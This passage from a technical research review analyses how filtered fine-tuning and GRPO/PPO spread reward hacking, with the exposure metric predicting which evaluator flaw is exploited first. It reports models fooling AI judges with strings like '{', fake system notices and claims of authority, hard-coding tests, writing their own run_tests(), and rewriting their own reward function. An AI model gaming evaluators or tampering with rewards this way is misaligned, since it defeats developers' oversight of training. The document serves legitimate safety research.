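For a given prompt, the average updates from SFT, plain policy gradient and GRPO point in the same direction, because subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. The methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt. At an acceptance rate p of 1%, the multiplier is 100 (1/p) for SFT with an equal quota per prompt, 1 for plain policy gradient and about 10 for GRPO. SFT with an equal quota therefore favours hard prompts, which have the most exploits among their accepted samples, even more strongly than GRPO does. If the developer keeps every passing sample instead, hard prompts contribute fewer samples, which cancels the 1/p multiplier, and SFT weights prompts as plain policy gradient does.

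In the steps that follow, SFT keeps training on the same fixed set of responses, while GRPO and PPO draw new ones after a few steps. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) used 3 sets of samples for expert iteration and 300 for GRPO. The three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning beat one round by 3.2 percentage points on the main test, and GRPO beat the three rounds by a further 7.7 points. Repetition therefore closed about 30% of the gap between a single round and GRPO. The other 70% can't be attributed to any one cause, because GRPO also learned from failed samples, used a higher learning rate and generated more responses.

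Xiong and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of rejected samples. In every iteration, they drew four responses to each of 1,024 prompts for both RAFT and GRPO. RAFT++, a variant that limits how far each update can move the policy, learned faster than GRPO at first, and its KL divergence from the starting model also rose faster. The entropy of its policy, which measures how varied the responses are, fell quickly. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Training on accepted samples alone is therefore not inherently slow, and expert iteration is probably slow more because of infrequent sampling and restarts than because it discards rejected samples.

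The drop in entropy may come partly from easy prompts. When all four responses pass, GRPO learns nothing from them, but RAFT trains on all four and makes them more likely. If all four used the same exploit, RAFT would keep reinforcing it after GRPO had stopped.

Repeated steps on old samples can also be safer for SFT than for policy gradients. *HexIt* (2026) trained a small policy, not a language model, to divide three-dimensional solids into six-sided blocks. Expert iteration improved the policy, but every policy-gradient method tested from the same starting point made it worse. PPO and GRPO collapsed when they took 1,000 steps per set of samples. When each round was stopped once KL divergence passed a limit, they took only 20 steps per round but still lost between a third and more than half of their successes by the third round. These runs were small and used settings chosen for fine-tuning,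 so they don't show that a well-tuned PPO would fail.

Evaluator errors also affect repeated filtering and reinforcement learning differently. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared training sets of equal size. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with copies of the others had no measurable effect on later performance, while replacing them with wrong programs lowered it by 2.57 percentage points. In another comparison, removing even three quarters of the correct programs made no measurable difference. According to the paper, reinforcement learning makes a wrongly rejected response less likely, whereas filtering only leaves it out of the training set.

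Wrongly rejecting correct solutions may matter more when some samples are exploits than that result suggests, because the sets with correct programs removed contained no wrong programs. If a policy produces 19 correct solutions for each exploit, and the evaluator rejects three quarters of the correct solutions but accepts every exploit, then exploits make up 17% of the filtered set. They would make up 5% if the evaluator accepted every correct solution.

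### Accuracy and speed in direct comparisons

Expert iteration sometimes matches or beats PPO on accuracy. Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and stopped each method when it no longer improved. Expert iteration took two rounds when it started from an SFT model and four or five when it started from a pretrained model. Cutting the samples per question from 96 to 4 required more rounds but far fewer samples in total, and lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

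Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found a clear advantage for PPO on the same problems. They pretrained models with 150 million parameters from scratch on collections of solved problems, each collection with its own format, and then tracked which format the models used. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, called TinyGSM. PPO moved nearly all of its output to TinyGSM within one pass through the training questions. In similar models, three rounds of expert iteration shifted the output only modestly towards TinyGSM.

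| Model | Sampling for filtered SFT | Filtered SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B after SFT | 2 rounds | 48% | 44% (PPO) |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B pretrained | 5 rounds | 31% | 32% (PPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 150M | 3 rounds | below 45% | 60% (PPO) |
| Xiong and colleagues, 7B | every iteration | 49.9% | 53.9% (GRPO), 51.8% (PPO) |

The rows use different models and tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. Zhao and colleagues suspect that restarting from the base model each round slowed the shift in format. Restarting can't be the whole explanation for the lower accuracy, since Havrilla and colleagues also restarted, with far larger models, and their expert iteration performed about as well as PPO.

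A format is not an exploit, but the tracking shows how quickly training can spread a pattern that starts in the minority. Faster convergence was not always better. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the pretraining data in the rival code format, PPO settled on that format instead, and overall accuracy fell. TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. A slower method gives researchers more time to notice such a change.

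Both experiments based the reward on known correct answers, so neither measures how fast each method would exploit a flawed evaluator. Havrilla and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPO did better than expert iteration against learned reward models. They suggest that PPO's KL penalty and limits on each update restrain over-optimisation, while expert iteration has no built-in protection. In practice, restarting from the base model provides some restraint, but this weakens as the training set fills with samples selected in earlier rounds.

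### Exploitation without reinforcement learning

Expert iteration can produce reward hacking by itself. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four kinds of task that rewarded undesirable answers, such as agreeing with a user's stated opinion. They ran 15 rounds of best-of-5, with 100 responses per kind of task in each round. Every response came from the model itself, which could reason in a scratchpad that the evaluator did not see.

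Reward hacking became 2.6 times as frequent on four kinds of task not used in training. The increase was 19 percentage points on a task where the model chose between a sound program and one written only to pass the given tests, including an incorrect one, and 1 point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own conduct. The model also reasoned more often about what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated, which may explain why the behavior spread.

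If the model had matched the distribution of selected responses exactly in each round, 15 rounds of best-of-5 would equal best-of-30-billion. Training on 400 responses per round surely fell far short of that, but the procedure was much more than a light warm start. Every prompt in these rounds rewarded an exploit, which is far from typical of real training, and the exploits were easy to find. The 2.6-fold increase is relative only to the same model before training. In separate SFT experiments by the same team, even honest responses raised the rate of hacking in most settings, so some of the increase may have come from fine-tuning in general.

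*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) used both expert iteration and PPO to train a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Afterwards the model occasionally rewrote its own reward function, although no training task had involved this. Other researchers later ran a small version of the series three times with the same kind of expert iteration and saw no such tampering. They stopped two of the runs after the second task because the exploitation was not spreading to later ones. When they let the model make several attempts within one context before selecting a response, it sometimes tampered with its reward. How the developer draws the samples can therefore matter as much as the number of rounds.

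### How many rounds count as preparation

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) offers a simple model of errors over repeated rounds. It concerns systems in which a cheap verifier either accepts a model's answer or sends the question to a stronger teacher. Let d be the rate of errors the verifier catches and b the rate of errors it accepts. One round of self-training changes them as follows:

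d_next = (1 − c)d

b_next = b − γ(d − d_next) + αb

Here c is the fraction of detectable errors that training removes. Learning to avoid those errors also removes some accepted ones, at a rate set by γ, but training on accepted errors adds more, at a rate set by α. The first effect fades as detectable errors run out, while the second continues.

With invented values of d = 0.8, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and γ = α = 0.05, accepted errors fall from 10% to 7.8% by the third round, then rise and pass 10% in the tenth. A developer who compared only the first few rounds would conclude that self-training reduces exploitation. In the paper's eight-round case, the two effects roughly offset each other at first, and the final error rate of 29.6% was still below the initial rate of accepted errors, but higher than the model predicts when training uses corrections instead of accepted answers.

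A rough test for best-of-n is to multiply the exploit's starting rate by nᵏ, which gives the highest rate it can reach on a prompt after k exactly fitted rounds. If an exploit starts at 0.01%, two rounds of best-of-10 can raise it to at most 1%, but after four rounds the bound is 100% and no longer limits the rate. With the 10 to 30 samples per prompt that Meta used for Llama 3, the third or fourth round can already amount to full optimisation against the evaluator. Best-of-4 takes about seven rounds to reach that point for the same exploit, provided the exploit outscores all other responses.

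A deterministic pass/fail filter has no comparable threshold on fixed prompts, since the bound stays at 1/p for any number of rounds. For such a filter, the point where true performance stops improving is a better guide. In Havrilla and colleagues' runs, this happened after two rounds when starting from an SFT model and after four or five when starting from a pretrained model. If the proxy reward keeps rising after that point, the extra reward probably comes from exploits, whether the next update is SFT or GRPO.

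## Which flaw reinforcement learning finds first

An evaluator usually has many flaws, and a policy trained against it exploits only some of them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used small AI judges to grade mathematics. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, often accepted meaningless answers such as a lone "{" when they were submitted directly, but a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against it did not learn to write them. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to grade more accurately. After about 450 steps of training against the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to earn high scores with single symbols and long runs of gibberish. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on how often the policy writes each kind of exploit before training.

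### Exposure

Reinforcement learning can make an exploit more common only if the policy writes it and the evaluator accepts it. For example, a judge that accepts "{" on every problem does no harm if the policy never writes it, and if the judge rejects "{", a policy that often writes it will learn to stop.

Suppose each training step uses N responses. The policy writes a pattern with propensity p̂, and the judge accepts it with false-positive rate f. On average, the pattern then earns

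exposure = N × p̂ × f

rewarded responses per step. With 256 responses, a pattern that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.5% of responses has an exposure of 1.2. The first collects rewards more than twice as fast, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. They also predicted that if exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the number of steps before it begins.

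An average error rate can hide this risk. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as natural selection among kinds of response, with a single false-positive rate for all wrong answers. In that model, wrong answers disappear whenever the evaluator accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The fine-tuned judge from Huang and colleagues' experiment easily meets this condition, since it accepts correct answers about 96 percentage points more often than ordinary wrong ones. Its errors on "{" hardly affect that average, because ordinary policies almost never write "{". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of evaluator errors, likewise concludes that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

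### Planting exploits at controlled rates

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in the fine-tuning data. They used 14 kinds of worthless answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues' collection. These included a lone "{", random characters, a fake system notice, a bare claim that the answer was correct, and the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model described earlier that was fine-tuned on 2,000 partly replaced answers. The researchers divided the patterns into three groups and made three versions of the set. In each version, one group's patterns each made up 0.3% of the examples, another's 1.2%, and the last group's 4.0%. They rotated these doses between versions so that every pattern appeared once at every dose. This arrangement, called a *Latin square*, keeps a pattern's dose separate from how readily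 a judge accepts it.

They then measured each pattern's propensity from 4,000 responses per policy and type of problem, calculated its exposure under each judge, and recorded the scores before training. The 36 main runs were:

- 24 core runs, which combined four judges, three fine-tuned policies, and either hard or easy problems
- 9 runs with three further judges on hard problems, to test whether the results transferred
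- 3 control runs on hard problems, from policies fine-tuned on the same correct answers with nothing replaced

The base policy solved the hard problems in about 17% of attempts and the easy ones in 76%. Each run had 300 GRPO steps, each with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Every 10 steps, the researchers collected 200 answers to separate problems and counted those that matched a pattern, were wrong, and passed the judge. Onset was the first of two consecutive checks at which a pattern's share had risen by at least five percentage points.

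### The pattern with the highest exposure came first

Exploitation began in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns and in none of the controls. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure.

| Score | Runs in which the first exploited pattern scored highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

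The AUROC, calculated from the 24 core runs, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. False-positive rate alone has a high AUROC, probably because it rules out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts. It is much worse at predicting which of several patterns that the judge does accept will be exploited first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

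The results also fit Huang and colleagues' puzzle. With identical starting policies, the more accurate judge led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the judge it came from led to exploitation in only one of three. That exploited run was the only one of the earlier judge's three in which any pattern's exposure was as high as in the other exploited runs.

In the main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a real training set is likely to contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs of patterns that were ranked differently by exposure than by either false-positive rate or propensity. The next table gives the range over two runs per pair.

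| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes, at steps 60 and 50 |
| | Empty explanation | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes, at step 40 twice |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
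| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty explanation | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes, at steps 60 and 50 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted which flaw reinforcement learning would find first in all six runs. These runs also help because the 12 exploited main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies and so were not independent. When the main and two-pattern runs are grouped by starting policy, exposure predicts correctly for all nine policies, propensity for four, and false-positive rate for two.

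In a third test, the researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four runs, while false-positive rate did so in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally been exploited first, and a different exploit took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 in the other. Fixing one flaw therefore delays reward hacking only briefly if another flaw has nearly the same exposure.

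### When exploitation began

Onset came close to being inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues' fit to the 12 first onsets is approximately

onset step = 281 / exposure^1.03.

A pattern with an exposure of 2 should take hold at about step 138, and one with an exposure of 4 at about step 67. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, which is roughly consistent with onset requiring a fixed number of rewards. Onset in the two-pattern runs fell within the predicted ranges but always came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The fit covers one policy and one set of training settings, and *SimHack* (2026) reports that the starting rate of hacking alone does not predict onset when the settings vary.

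In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. That cutoff depends partly on the length of the runs, so it is not a general safety threshold. By the fitted formula, a pattern with an exposure of 1 needs about 280 of the 300 steps to take hold, and one with an exposure of 0.1 would need about 3,000. The second figure is a long extrapolation, and a rare pattern might vanish before then. Still, a run ten times as long could plausibly find flaws that these runs missed.

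Without planting, the 14 patterns were too rare to test. They appeared in only 19 of the base policy's 174,760 responses, so their exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all of them. One round of filtering at a 20% acceptance rate would multiply that by at most five, to less than a tenth of 1.92. Filtering this model's own samples once would therefore probably not have made these exploits common enough for reinforcement learning to find. This conclusion does not extend to other models, since the 7-billion-parameter policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment found similar exploits without planting.

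The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether a higher dose makes exploitation more likely. In the core runs, none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern led to exploitation at the 0.3% dose, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend was in the expected direction but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The test had little power because all nine cases of exploitation involved only four patterns. Even the most extreme result possible with those four patterns would have given p = 0.017.

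### Later takeovers

Another exploit sometimes replaces the first one to spread. This happened by step 300 in three of the four two-pattern runs where exposure and false-positive rate pointed to different patterns. In those three runs, the other planted pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

"Thought process:" replaced "{" because GRPO compares responses within a group, so a pattern becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average response. At the start of the runs with Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the average acceptance rate was about 21%. Both "{" (69%) and "Thought process:" (86%) could therefore gain, and "{" gained first because the policy wrote it more often. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average rose towards 69%, and only "Thought process:" still had an advantage.

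In all six runs where a later exploit replaced the first, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, the later exploit had the higher false-positive rate. Exposure at the start therefore predicts the first exploit, while false-positive rate has more influence on the eventual one, provided the policy still writes it. In the fourth two-pattern run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern the evaluator accepted more readily, and the first exploit remained.

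### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Exploitation began only on hard problems. The core runs form 12 pairs that differ only in difficulty. Exploitation began on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none (p = 0.016, or 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). Patterns on easy problems did not spread even at exposures as high as 9.4, almost five times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard problems.

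The advantage formula in GRPO explains much of this difference. As noted earlier, an accepted response has an advantage of √((1 − a)/a) when the evaluator accepts a share a of the group. That expression uses a standard deviation that divides the squared deviations by the group size. The GRPO version that Lyu and colleagues used, like the one in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), divides them by one less, which is 7 for a group of eight. An accepted response then has an advantage of

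√(7/8) × √((1 − a)/a) = √(7(1 − a)/(8a)).

If one of eight responses passes, its advantage is 2.47. If five pass, each has an advantage of 0.72, and if all eight pass, the advantage is zero. Early on, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, and 61% to 67% on easy ones, which gives 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore received about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on hard problems as on easy ones.

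Rejected attempts widen the gap. For a large group, a pattern with false-positive rate f has an average advantage of

(f − a) / √(a(1 − a)).

With the more accurate judge, "{" passes 63% of the time. Its average advantage is about 1.1 when a is 20% and almost exactly zero when a is 64%. On easy problems, the policy did no better by writing "{" than by giving its usual answer. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this expression by propensity to get a second score, which had an AUROC of 0.993 on the core runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. This score also helps explain the wrong prediction in the blocking test. Exposure had favoured the fake system notice, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, barely above the average of 26%, and it did not spread.

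The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so they differed in more than difficulty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides independent evidence from training a small mathematics model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems also helped, but many reduced its accuracy, sometimes to below its starting level. In one such case, the model had earned its reward by writing the right number for a geometry problem without any reasoning. The answer key was correct, so this was an exploit only because the developer wanted valid reasoning. It still shows how GRPO can reinforce a lucky shortcut when little else earns reward.

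Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns can bias training by question difficulty. The software that Lyu and colleagues used can turn this division off. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces unstable training to the large advantages that rare rewards receive, in a setting where some of those rewards are wrong. Without the division, the advantage of an accepted response would be 1 − a, which is 0.77 to 0.81 on the hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on the easy ones, so the gap would narrow but not close.

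### Exploits that come with correct answers

All 14 planted patterns replace the answer, so a response cannot both use one and solve the problem. Other exploits can appear in responses that also solve the problem, and their spread depends on more than exposure. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

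The model put "Certainly" at the start of mostly correct solutions. Soon nearly every response earned the reward, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and invented the output.

Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. They recorded how often the model initially used each phrase and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases made accuracy collapse if they were associated with wrong answers, and usually made it stall if they were associated with correct ones. Rare phrases tended to disappear if they were associated with wrong answers. Those associated with correct answers could still spread, because training made correct solutions more common and these were more likely to contain the phrases.

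Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with AI judges that gave a bonus for a single irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The two features exploited latest, from steps 460 and 478, were much less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones early in training. The features exploited from steps 68 and 116 were about equally common in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced the rewarded features in the two settings without hacking. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a feature's link to success from that of its starting frequency, but the results agree with the arithmetic experiment.

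Even a perfect filter can make an exploit of this kind more common before reinforcement learning begins. This happens with "Certainly" if the word appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

### How filtering changes the pressure

Fine-tuning on evaluator-approved samples makes the model produce accepted exploits more often, which gives reinforcement learning more chances to reinforce them. It also raises the overall acceptance rate, which reduces each exploit's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

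Suppose all prompts are alike and a test suite gives each program a fixed verdict. Exploits are a share s of accepted responses, and filtering leaves s unchanged. With 256 responses per step, the policy produces 256 × s × a accepted exploits, each with the advantage derived above. The total push towards exploits is

256 × s × a × √(7(1 − a)/(8a)) = 256 × √(7/8) × s × √(a(1 − a)).

The push is therefore largest at an acceptance rate of 50%, and it is as strong at 20% as at 80%. The next table uses the earlier example of a policy that is correct 19% of the time and exploits the tests 1% of the time, so s is 5%. If each round of filtering moves the policy halfway to the filtered distribution, its acceptance rate reaches 60% after one round and 95% after four.

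| Acceptance rate | Exposure | Advantage of each exploit | Push by the formula | Push with groups of 8 | Push if unanimous groups are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no warm start) | 2.6 | 1.87 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 60% (one round) | 7.7 | 0.76 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 95% (four rounds) | 12.2 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

A mild warm start increases the push towards exploits by roughly a quarter to a third, while a strong one cuts it by about half or more. Exposure rises almost fivefold with the strong warm start, which on its own would suggest the opposite effect. The flat results on easy problems suggest that the push is the better guide. However, the patterns in those problems passed only some of the time, while the same exploit passes a test suite every time.

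The formula applies the average acceptance rate to every group, but the rate varies between real groups of eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of a GRPO update for each possible group. They show that at an acceptance rate of 5% or 95%, the average update from a group of eight is 54% of the size of the update from a very large group. The fifth column applies this correction. At 95% acceptance, all eight responses are accepted in about two thirds of groups, and these groups contribute nothing. On hard prompts, the formula also overstates the advantage of each accepted response, an error that *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. At a true acceptance rate of 5%, the formula gives an advantage of 4.1, but the maximum possible in a group of eight is 2.47.

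Some developers discard unanimous groups and sample new ones until the batch is full, as in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This removes most of the protection that a strong warm start provides, as the last column shows. The push at 95% acceptance is then 4.2, close to the 4.8 without a warm start, because training concentrates on groups where some responses still fail.

Hard prompts have a similar effect. If a warm start raises acceptance to 95% on most prompts but leaves it at 20% on some, each of those hard prompts exerts as much pressure as before. The pressure can be even greater because exploits usually make up more of the accepted responses on hard prompts. Suppose the evaluator accepts every correct response and 1% of wrong ones. With groups of eight, a batch of prompts gives a push of 0.2 if the policy solves them 80% of the time, 3.2 if it solves them 20% of the time, and 6.0 if it solves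 them 1% of the time. A small set of hard prompts can therefore supply most of the pressure even when the average acceptance rate is high.

These figures measure how strongly training pushes toward exploits at first, not how far exploits will spread. Honest solutions receive the same advantage per response and are 19 times as common in the example, so training increases them too. An exploit overtakes them only if it is easier to learn or works on more prompts. The policy can use a fixed string such as "{" on any problem, whereas a correct answer usually works on only one.

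### Planted strings and filtered samples

Lyu and colleagues chose the planted doses independently of the judge, but a real filter keeps more of the patterns that its judge accepts most often. If the same judge filters the samples and then scores reinforcement learning, its false-positive rate for a flaw affects both how often the fine-tuned model produces that flaw and how often reinforcement learning rewards it.

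Repeated filtering can therefore change which flaw reinforcement learning finds first. In one two-pattern run, the claim of authority had an exposure of 3.33 and a false-positive rate of 61%, while the empty explanation had an exposure of 1.35 and a false-positive rate of 90%. After one or two rounds of filtering with that judge, the claim of authority would still have the higher exposure, but after three rounds the empty explanation would. This calculation assumes exact fitting and equal use of each pattern on every problem.

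Natural exploits also look less uniform than planted strings. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with test suites that accept some wrong programs. Before training, three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, which the incomplete tests rewarded. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and close to half of the reward given in error went to real bugs. Gupta and Joshi note that accuracy on separate tasks barely changed. These wrong programs are tied to particular tasks, so even with high exposure they need not take over as rapidly as a string accepted on most problems can.

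## Why a higher starting rate does not always bring earlier exploitation

Exposure predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first when all the flaws were available in the same run. But a developer deciding whether to fine-tune before reinforcement learning has to compare separate runs, which differ in more than their starting rates of exploitation. In these comparisons, exploits sometimes take longer to become dominant in a policy that starts with a higher rate of them.

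### Comparing whole recipes

For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems, using 33 recipes. A recipe is a starting policy, an order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program, but did not show the function. The model could earn the full reward by writing its own run_tests() and a program that passed it. In the other 20 runs, passing the example tests in the prompt was enough, so the model could hard-code their answers.

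Onset in SimHack was the first step at which at least half of all responses were exploits. Lyu and colleagues had used a much lower threshold, a rise of five percentage points, so onset in SimHack depends more on how fast an exploit spreads after the policy has found it.

Some policies with higher starting rates reached onset later, possibly because the starting rate is only a rough guide to what training will reward. It includes failed attempts, as well as overly lenient home-made tests attached to correct programs that would have earned the reward anyway. Exposure, by contrast, counts only exploits that the evaluator accepts.

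Onset also moved when the starting policy stayed the same. It came earlier with more responses per prompt, partly because each step then included more responses. With 16 prompts per step, going from 16 to 64 responses per prompt raised the total from 256 to 1,024 responses per step, which quadrupled exposure. Onset can therefore come after fewer steps even if it takes just as many responses. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard also brought onset forward compared with many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with an exploit the policy has already found.

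The researchers ran each of eight recipes ten times with different random seeds, and the onset of exploitation varied between runs of the same recipe. When they split each recipe's ten runs in half, the median onsets of the two halves differed by 23.5% on average. If a fine-tuned model starts exploiting 20% sooner than its base model in a single pair of runs, the difference could therefore easily be chance.

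### Predicting onset by simulation

The researchers built a simulator that predicts onset without training the target model. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else. Each simulated step has three parts:

1. Draw random outcomes for the prompts that the recipe schedules.
2. Score each outcome relative to the others on the same prompt, as GRPO does.
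3. Adjust the probabilities on all prompts, including those not drawn, by amounts learned from real runs.

The last part of the simulator lets an exploit spread from one prompt to another. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then used it to predict the results of eight recipes on the larger model. Each prediction required only the recipe and samples taken from the larger model before training.

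The method's predicted median onsets were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Both methods predicted the onset with zero error for one recipe that used a low learning rate, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers then recorded the final step. Excluding that recipe raises the average errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

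The researchers also used the simulator to choose prompt orders. They designed several by hand, used its predictions to pick four, and trained on those. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. It is unclear how much the simulator contributed, because the researchers did not train on the orders they rejected. Still, reordering the same prompts for the same policy nearly doubled the time to onset without changing the starting rate.

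All eight recipes for the larger model started from the same policy, so the results don't show how well the simulator would predict the effect of a warm start.

### When exploits gain on correct answers

Moya and colleagues derive a condition that helps explain why policies with the same starting rate can diverge. They sort responses into correct answers (G), exploits (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, s is the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the exploit share. The log-odds of exploits against correct answers are

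z = log(q / (1 − q)).

Under idealised policy-gradient training, with a fixed pass/fail evaluator that accepts every correct answer, they change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The exploit share grows whenever the expression in square brackets is positive.

The term q‖s_H − s_G‖², which the paper calls *hack bias*, is never negative. Exploits contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses.

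The other term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, depends on whether learning to be correct also makes exploits more likely. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. Suppose correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and exploits are shorter still. Training towards correct programs then pushes the policy towards short programs, which favours exploits most. If exploits were longer than correct programs, the same push would favour correct programs over exploits.

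Together, the terms set a threshold. The exploit share grows only if

q > −(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) / ‖s_H − s_G‖².

In the simplest case, a policy chooses between one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate score for each. The threshold is then one half, so exploits become a smaller share of accepted responses if they start out rarer than correct answers. In the earlier example, where exploits were 5% of accepted responses, they would become more common at first, but their share of accepted responses would still fall. Real networks share parameters between responses, which can raise or lower this threshold.

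Moya and colleagues tested the condition in small simulations with shared parameters, all starting at an acceptance rate of two thirds. Their settings imply an initial threshold of 25%. Correctness rose throughout when the starting exploit share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

They then held the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers. This left hack bias at 1.2 but set leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness soon declined with leakage at +1, declined later at −1, and rose throughout at −3. The same starting share and acceptance rate therefore led to opposite outcomes.

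In one test, researchers gave the language model Qwen2-0.5B a warm start by fine-tuning it to replace digits according to given rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that the model could copy to pass. The fine-tuning set was 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% rejected answers. Half of the accepted examples were therefore exploits, which made the warm start badly contaminated. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

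Evaluator-filtered fine-tuning could change each part of the equation:

- **Exploit share.** A fixed pass/fail filter leaves the share on each prompt unchanged, but it can raise the overall share, because it raises acceptance most on hard prompts, where exploits make up more of what passes.
- **Leakage.** Fine-tuning changes how the three groups resemble one another. After the model has learned to avoid malformed answers, for example, most of the remaining rejected answers may be near misses. The simulations show that such a change could help or hinder exploits, but Moya and colleagues did not measure leakage before and after filtering.
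- **Speed.** The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 at 20% acceptance, 0.24 at 60% and 0.05 at 95%. A strong warm start therefore slows the change in either direction. GRPO weakens this slowdown because it divides by the standard deviation.

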